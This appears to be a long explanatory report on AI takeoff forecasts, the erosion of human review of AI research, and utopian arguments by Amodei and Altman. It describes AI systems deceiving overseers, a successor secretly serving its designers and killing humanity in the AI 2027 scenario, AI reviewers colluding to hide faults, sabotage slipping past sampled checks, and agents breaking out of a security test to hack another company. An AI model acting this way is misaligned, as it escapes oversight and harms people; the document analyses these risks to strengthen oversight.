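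In 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials nearly always follow its recommendations, so they have little control. American and Chinese AI systems each warn their own military about the other side's weapons, and both countries rapidly build robot factories. In 2029, the two sides agree to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, which secretly serves the systems that designed it. Most diseases are curable by then, and people live on a generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. In 2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

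In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in dozens of outside experts, who question isolated copies about past research. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. It speeds up algorithmic progress only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold that Agent-4 had reached by then. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but researchers can see this in its reasoning and use what they learn to train an aligned successor. Meanwhile, the US government takes over most of the computing capacity of OpenBrain's American competitors, which restores the country's lead over China. By February 2028, after a slowdown of only a few months, the speed-up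 has reached 200-fold.

Human researchers fall behind in this ending as well. In April 2028, Safer-4 is far better than any person in every field. AI systems teach the technical staff "at a maddeningly slow rate", and some of the staff beg for more time. The argument that Safer-4 is safe to use, called its safety case, looks sound, but AI systems wrote most of it.

This ending goes well because the alignment methods work, which the vote alone could not guarantee. Kokotajlo and colleagues call its technical assumptions optimistic. A committee of about ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, keeps control, and the scenario leaves open whether they will give up that power. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse either ending as a plan. In July 2026 they published their own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would spread the transition over perhaps a decade through an agreement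 between the major powers, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### How the forecasts moved

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can be much later than the most likely year if long delays are possible.

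By December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had a new model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and an error had exaggerated the help from partly automated systems. Updated trends, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year. Lifland's own median moved less, from 2030 to early 2032, because he had already distrusted the old model's early dates.

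The new model also predicted a slower takeoff. In its median case, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the one before, so better research taste alone could not keep progress accelerating. But the doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within one year, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

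The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had estimated earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would need to be able to complete before it could take over all coding, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

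In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates with more confidence. The three now relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, and also used AI companies' revenue. They also accounted for the time it takes to train new models, which made their predicted takeoffs somewhat slower.

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it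 a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

These forecasts rely heavily on one estimate from one company. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic gained mostly from a new kind of training, much of the case for revising the forecasts disappears. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the group's model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. This is a reason to doubt the model, yet one of the new forecasts still uses it, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. Simpler methods do give similar dates, mostly between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

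### The scenario's calendar and the real one

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events so far and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The table adds some later developments.

| In the scenario | In reality |
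|---|---|
| AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 percent |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October 2025 |
| China starts to merge its AI companies into one project in mid-2026 | There was no public sign of this by August 2026 |
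| AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 2.4 |

The measures behind the 65 percent average varied widely. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's effect on research speed was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres had pulled the average up. Someone, evidently one of the scenario's authors, replied that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed most of the shortfall in research speed to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

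AI's contribution to the pace of progress had appeared to be behind the scenario, but after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculate that it is now five months ahead. The size of the lead depends on the method. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level around the end of 2026, so the lead would be only a month or two.

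In other ways, December 2026 does not look much like the scenario. The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed, and Kokotajlo no longer expects any company to get as far ahead as OpenBrain does. If several companies were nearly tied, a single committee could not slow down the whole industry, but competition for customers might lead them to show the public new abilities sooner.

### A century in a decade

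Governments could fall behind even if AI systems never deceived anyone or made any decisions. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining that all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 had happened within ten years, while people thought and made decisions at their usual speed.

The Manhattan Project began in 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three years later. If events had moved ten times as fast, the bombing would have come less than four months after the project began. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at that speed it would have lasted about 31 hours. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after learning of the missiles in 1962, and his advisers used that time to argue over an air strike. They would have had about 14 hours instead.

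People invented all the technology in this example and made all the decisions, but they would struggle to keep up because elections, treaties and court cases would take as long as before. The comparison probably exaggerates how evenly progress would speed up. Software could change much faster than people could build factories or run medical trials. Governments could use AI to analyse problems and draft laws more quickly, but they would then depend on it to understand what they were deciding.

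### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers take the possibility of such a takeoff seriously but disagree about how it would go. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI systems would develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but differed on what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

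Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use. This supports one of the scenario's central assumptions, that the public would see the most important systems late or not at all. The sample is too small to represent the field, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, more than a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

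### What a scenario can show

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about an 11 percent chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview about the scenario, Lifland acknowledges that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through specific possibilities is still valuable, even when they are unlikely.

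The forecast's detail allows it to be checked against events, which is how Lifland and Kokotajlo could measure where they had predicted too fast a pace. It also shows gaps that a growth curve would not, such as a promise to share models that covers only public releases, or an oversight committee that first meets when the AI system already runs much of the company.

A scenario cannot establish how likely its events are, and this one becomes less reliable as it goes on. The stages up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends. From late 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues have to guess the strategies of AI systems more capable than themselves, a task they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The outcome also depends heavily on the breakthrough of March 2027, after which people can no longer read the AI systems' reasoning. They write that if the first systems to automate AI research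 still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be considerably more optimistic.

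## How would people go from deciding to watching?

People could lose control of AI research without deciding to give it up. Suppose an AI company requires a person to approve every change to its training code. When AI systems start writing changes faster than the staff can read them, the company lets small ones through automatically. Later it adds an AI reviewer, which sends the staff only the changes that look risky. They approve most of these, because the explanations are clear and more changes are waiting. Eventually they only get a weekly summary of changes already in use. Each step was a reasonable way to clear a backlog, but together the steps moved the staff from in the loop to on the loop to out of it.

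### More work than people can read

The backlog could become enormous. Chan and colleagues arrive at their figure of 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI with a simple division:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researcher-days a day

The 500,000-token figure is the average models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Real research might take ten times more or ten times fewer, so the range is two million to 200 million. The estimate counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve customers.

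Now suppose the company has 2,000 people who can review research, and each works eight hours a day.

| AI researchers | Researcher-days of work for each person to review, per day | Time for each researcher-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1,000 | 29 seconds |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 2.9 seconds |
| 200 million | 100,000 | 0.3 seconds |

Even at the lowest estimate, each person has less than half a minute to judge a day of research. The amount of text is the same in every row, five billion tokens per person per day. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than a century of full-time work to read one day's share. Hiring would not solve the problem either, because spending an hour on each researcher-day would take 250,000 reviewers even at the lowest estimate.

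Nobody reviews human research this thoroughly, and much of the text would record failed attempts that don't matter, so the company could check a sample instead. If its 2,000 people spent an hour on each researcher-day they checked, they would cover 16,000 of the two million, or 0.8 percent. A fault that occurs once in every thousand researcher-days would appear about 16 times in that sample, so someone would probably notice it. A fault that occurs only once, such as a single act of sabotage, would have a 0.8 percent chance of being in the sample, so the checkers would almost certainly miss it.

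The company could also reserve human approval for a few important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. People could then spend days on each one and ask for more evidence before they agreed, though most of the evidence would still come from AI systems.

Companies today are far below these ratios. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1,000 in the table, because an hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of an expert's. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. But agent time had exceeded human time only since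 June.

### How well do people check AI's work?

Large volumes of work are hard to check partly because people often miss faults even when they have only one piece to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that an automatic test caught, and in the last two it had a fault that the test missed. Participants knew that passing the test did not prove the code was right. They could read the code, try it out and question the agent before handing the code over.

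They missed 43 of the 71 silent faults with results. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they probably used some of the extra time for repairs.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Right after one, participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the silent fault, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the pattern is worrying because a good AI system would produce long runs of correct work between faults. Feedback may help more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they caught 18 of 35 silent faults, up from 10 of 36, though practice may explain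 part of this improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

The participants had no stake in the code, so professionals might do better. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. They completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent.

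AI-written code may have improved over those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But the changes did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habit better than a considered increase in trust, but the evidence is only suggestive, because better code would also need fewer comments.

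Clearer explanations of what an agent has done may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The third tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display than when they used the old one.

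Many participants who accepted a wrong answer did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a problem for anyone who reviews AI research through summaries, because a summary can describe a sensible plan and omit the step where the agent failed to follow it. Reading the full record instead would take too long.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two other causes of poor checking. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. A company could reduce the second problem by asking reviewers to write down their own judgement first, but each review would then take longer.

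### Losing the skill to judge

People need skill to check work, and they may lose that skill when they stop doing the work themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that people who become less involved in AI research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Dissanayake and colleagues discuss, called this one of the "ironies of automation". Workers become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

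Skill did matter in the Python experiment. Beginners caught 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people may not learn to check code just by managing agents that write it. However, the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It also compared different people instead of following the same people as their skills declined, so it suggests how much skill helps but not how quickly people would lose it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one of 12 regular AI users said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

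Companies may also lose chances for people to learn from one another. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over this work, and one team has stopped the sessions. This saves time, and the agents may give better advice, but the sessions probably also taught newer staff how the systems work.

Deliberate practice could slow the loss. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise AI agents, some developers keep part of the supervision for themselves so that they continue to understand the work. A company could require this and have staff do some research without AI, as long as it accepted the lower output. Practice would help less once AI systems used methods that no person had learned, because staff would then have to study new ideas as well as maintain old skills. A fast takeoff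 would give them little time for that.

### Why checking gets more expensive

Human review takes up a larger share of a project when everything else speeds up. Suppose a company's project takes nine days of work and one day of review. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the work takes 0.9 days and the review is more than half of the total time. Skipping the review would then let the company finish projects more than twice as fast, when before it would have saved only a tenth of the time.

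A pause also holds up more progress when research is faster. If research goes ten times as fast as today, a five-week safety evaluation delays as much progress as is now made in about a year. Managers who would happily wait five weeks today might be much less willing to put off a year's worth of medical research or new products.

But mistakes also do more damage. A flaw in a model that does most of a company's research could affect thousands of experiments before anyone found it, so an early check might save time overall. AI can speed up many tests too. The hardest step to speed up is people understanding the results, and a company could protect time for this by planning other work for its chips in the meantime.

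OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a security test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. The next week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. A company can therefore restrict one model without leaving its chips idle, but for the same reason the restriction may barely slow its research as a whole.

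### Competitors who check less

A company with no competitors could slow its research to allow careful checking. Competition makes that harder, and more so as research speeds up. Suppose a company has a lead that would take its nearest rival three months to close at today's pace. A two-week check uses up about a sixth of that lead. If both companies' research became ten times as fast, the rival could close the same gap in about nine days, and a two-week check would put the careful company behind.

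This can happen even if no company wants weaker checks. If companies that check less get better models sooner, they can attract more customers and investment, and the others have to loosen their own rules or fall behind. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would do little if other well-funded companies raced ahead. Anthropic argues that a useful slowdown would need participation from several leading companies, clear rules for when it starts and ends, and oversight they all trust.

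The pressure would be weaker if customers punished carelessness. A hospital or a bank might prefer a slightly older model with a good safety record, and one serious accident could hurt a company more than a few weeks' delay would. A law that required the same checks of everyone would also remove much of the advantage of skipping them, at least in the countries that enforced it. OpenAI's two-week stop shows that competition does not prevent every pause, though it came after an incident that was hard to ignore.

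### AI checks AI

When AI produces too much work for people to check, the obvious answer is to have AI review it. Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* that people at the leading companies increasingly use AI both to write tests and to check code. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision.

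The computer scientist Martin Monperrus wants to go further, arguing in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that AI agents can now achieve every stated goal of code review at lower cost. He calls compulsory human review of their code a dead end because it gives no real assurance and can't keep up. The experiments on supervision partly support him. If people miss most of the silent faults and still feel confident, their approval gives less assurance than it appears to. Evidence that people check badly is therefore also an argument for removing them from the process, even if nobody has shown that AI checks well.

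There is some evidence against handing all review to AI. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted also made the code longer and more complex. Adoption is an imperfect measure because developers may reject good advice, and newer AI reviewers may be better. Still, the findings suggest that AI and human reviewers are not yet interchangeable. Some developers use both because, as one says in *The Work Behind Delegation*, "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

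If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent will get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, could easily miss the same faults. A reviewer with similar aims might also help a model hide something. AI companies' monitoring systems have already missed some unwanted behaviour by their models, and Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

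Clark gives an example of how small errors could add up when AI systems build their own successors. If an alignment method is 99.9 percent accurate in each generation and nobody corrects the errors, its accuracy falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. Even at one generation a month, 50 generations would take more than four years, so people would have time to correct some errors if they could still recognise them.

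A company can test its AI reviewers by planting known faults and counting how many they catch. It can also use reviewers from a different developer, and have people examine a random sample of the work the AI approved. These checks would give people good reasons to trust an AI reviewer or to stop trusting it, but they are less reliable if the reviewer can tell which faults were planted.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

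In the US stock market, machines have already made decisions too quickly for people to intervene. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The futures regulator, the CFTC, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and published it that September.

At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a large fund began selling futures on the S&P 500 share index to protect itself against falling prices. It planned to sell 75,000 of these contracts, known as E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund left the selling to an algorithm that was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

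High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, although there were few new buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The index fell by about 3 percent in four minutes, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*.

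At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010) credits this pause with giving traders time to place new orders, which led to the recovery. The futures stopped falling, but as CME Group pointed out in its testimony, the stock market had no such safeguard and kept falling steeply. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official report also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds.

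People had made their decisions before that afternoon, when they wrote the rules for selling and pausing, and nobody approved the individual trades. The pause came in time because a machine applied it; a committee could not have met in five seconds. The exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission later agreed to test a similar rule for shares, which would stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10 percent or more within five minutes.

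The comparison with AI research holds only in part. A price is a single number that everyone can see, and a sudden fall is an obvious sign of trouble. Nobody has such a simple measure of whether an AI system's research is going wrong, so it would be much harder to write a rule for when to stop. The exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a discovery or reliably recall a model that has copied itself to other computers. Unlike the trading programs, an AI system might plan to avoid a pause, and people might ask it to design the next safeguard.

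The crash was also short, and people noticed it within minutes because they were losing money. In a fast takeoff, people might hand over one decision after another for months because the results were good, and nothing would look like a crash.

### Don't managers already do this?

People have long directed work that they can't follow in detail, by setting goals, judging results and replacing people who do badly. The head of a car company may be unable to design an engine, and voters choose governments without reading most of the laws those governments pass. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff end up in much the same position as a board of directors. Boards control companies, so on this view the staff are still in control, in a more senior role.

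This is a good reason not to treat every unread line of code as a loss of control. But managers can direct work they don't understand partly because other people do. An engineer who thinks an engine is unsafe can warn the board, resign or go to a regulator. Voters similarly rely on courts, journalists and opposition parties, which have their own reasons to expose a government's mistakes. If copies of one AI system do the research, check it and write the summaries, a manager who asks for a second opinion may get the same opinion again.

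Managers also need to see results while they can still act on them. A board that meets every three months can usually correct a bad strategy at its next meeting. If the company did research ten times as fast as it does today, it would get through two and a half years' worth of work between meetings. The board could meet more often, but its members would not think any faster. Voters would have an even harder time, because elections are usually years apart.

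A board can dismiss a chief executive because someone else can do the job. A company that no longer has people who can do its research might have to either follow an AI system's advice or stop work while its rivals continue. Its managers would keep the legal right to refuse the advice but would hardly ever use it. The same could happen to governments and whole economies, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

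A company could test how far this has gone by occasionally rejecting an AI system's recommendation and asking staff to work out an alternative. If they can do it in a reasonable time, the comparison with ordinary management still holds.

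## Why might it be a utopia?

Optimists hope that very advanced AI will bring health, wealth and leisure to nearly everyone. They also hope that machines will make decisions more accurately and impartially than people do, and that people will no longer have to earn a living or make hard choices that machines can make better. A country could have any of these benefits without the others. For example, it might cure cancer and still have corrupt courts.

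The best-known recent versions of the utopian argument come from the heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both men gain if people believe them. Amodei has said he avoided the subject for years partly because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists.

### Decades of biology in a few years

The fullest argument for abundance is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei describes them together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

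Amodei estimates that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back, because the same few researchers make them repeatedly, often in small projects that nobody expected much from. Many also came late. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who run them.

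Amodei doesn't expect a much larger speed-up, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year, because intelligence can't quickly remove some limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, laws and habits slow the use of new treatments, and nothing can get round the laws of physics. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mentions AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That proof is weak evidence about the speed of medicine, because mathematics has few of these limits.

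Amodei predicts that this progress would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, which is well beyond the trend he cites of about 2 percent a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. His lifespan prediction is weaker still. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, and he accepts that slowing ageing would need different methods.

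He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people and institutions as well as inventions. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 per person, roughly the level in sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, close to China's today. He hopes that about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries in the same period.

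Abundance therefore requires that a lack of intelligence be the main limit on science, that new treatments become cheap, and that governments or markets deliver them widely. It doesn't require a fast takeoff. Amodei wrote in a footnote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine because other limits would take over. If cures arrive five to ten years after powerful AI, a takeoff of nine months instead of three years would bring them forward by little more than two years. He also thought the pace he described was close to the fastest society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

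### A gentle singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) covers more than science but argues in less detail. He thinks progress has always depended on ideas and the energy to carry them out, and he expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. Robots could run whole supply chains and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they can't afford today.

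Altman calls this gentle because people get used to each advance before the next one comes. They are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a good novel. Progress that looks vertical in advance looks flat in hindsight. But Altman also suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month, which is 120 times the normal pace. That is twelve times as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade, in which governments already had only hours for decisions that had taken days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

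### How their positions have changed

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) still described a much better world ahead but dealt mostly with the dangers on the way there. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He foresaw at most a slight slowdown, if democracies kept advanced chips from those countries and used the lead to build more carefully.

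By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a feedback loop he had mentioned only in a footnote in 2024. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He still believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

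On 30 November, Amodei made the proposal more specific. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that a runaway process might need six more generations of models, so the waits would add only twelve weeks in total. A fixed wait would matter more if generations became very short, since 14 days adds about 15 percent to a three-month generation but would double a two-week one.

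*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman said people were already "in the singularity" and that it would be hugely positive. But in September he joined the call for a slowdown, as *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports. Then, on the same day as Amodei's announcement, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman and Amodei both still expect abundance, but they now consider the speed of its arrival a danger.

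### Fairer and more accurate decisions

Abundance would not settle disagreements about what is fair, and Amodei is more tentative about whether AI could help with them. Laws are meant to be impartial but use vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which people interpret with their own biases. He suggests that AI is the first technology that can make such broad judgements in a repeatable way. Researchers could study how a system learned to judge and look inside it for hidden bias, which they can't do with a human judge. He would have AI assist judges, not replace them, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to it. Altman said in November that people should not surrender decision-making to advanced AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*.

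For machines to judge better, people need a way to tell which judgements are better. No test can show whether a five-year sentence was fair in the way that engineers can find out whether a bridge stands up. A repeatable judgement can also be biased. Suppose an AI system tends to reject disability claims from people who write badly. An official with the same habit would affect one office, while the system would affect every applicant in the country. The bias should at least be easier to detect, because an auditor could submit badly written and well-written versions of the same claim and compare the results. This helps only if outsiders are allowed to run such tests and someone has the power to correct the system.

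Better decisions would also have to come in time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### A life without work

Amodei finds the future of work the hardest subject in his essay. As long as AI does only 90 percent of a job, people can become more productive and better paid by doing the rest. Even after AI is better at everything, people may keep jobs where it is expensive, especially physical ones. He expects AI eventually to become so cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He suggests that a universal basic income could be part of a solution, and that AI systems could run the economy and give people resources, using values that ultimately came from humans to decide what to reward.

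According to O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, Altman opposes any future in which people only do tasks that AI chooses to reward. O'Shei replies that this is already happening, because programmers who refuse to use AI lose out to colleagues who do. Altman expects people to keep inventing work for themselves. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and Altman hopes the jobs of the distant future will look even more fake to us but still feel important to the people who do them. He thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people and not much about machines.

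Relief from work requires an income that doesn't depend on wages and that nobody can easily take away. A pension guaranteed by law comes much closer to this than a yearly gift from an AI company. Amodei warns that ordinary people could also lose their political influence once the economy no longer needs them, and this danger is central to the case against this future.

Relief from responsibility goes further than relief from work, since someone who never works may still choose where to live, whom to marry and how to vote. Neither executive promises to take those choices away. Amodei worries that AI systems might "puppet" people by telling them what to do and say at every moment. Their lives might go well but would lack freedom and any pride in accomplishment. Anyone who welcomes this relief has to believe that most choices are a burden and that people lose little by giving them up.

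### The Culture and its Minds

The best-known picture of a happy life under the care of machines is the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation in a series of novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began in 1987. Minds, machines far more intelligent than any person, run its ships and artificial worlds. The Culture has no money and hardly any laws. People live for centuries, change sex if they like and release drugs from their glands at will. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks describes their work as play or a hobby.

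They are passive only in the sense that the Minds could manage without them. They travel, master games, hold parties and even vote on whether to go to war. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his world whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It could, but it points out that people still climb mountains when an aircraft could take them to the top. Amodei makes the same point about cycling up a mountain, which he enjoys even though other people are much faster.

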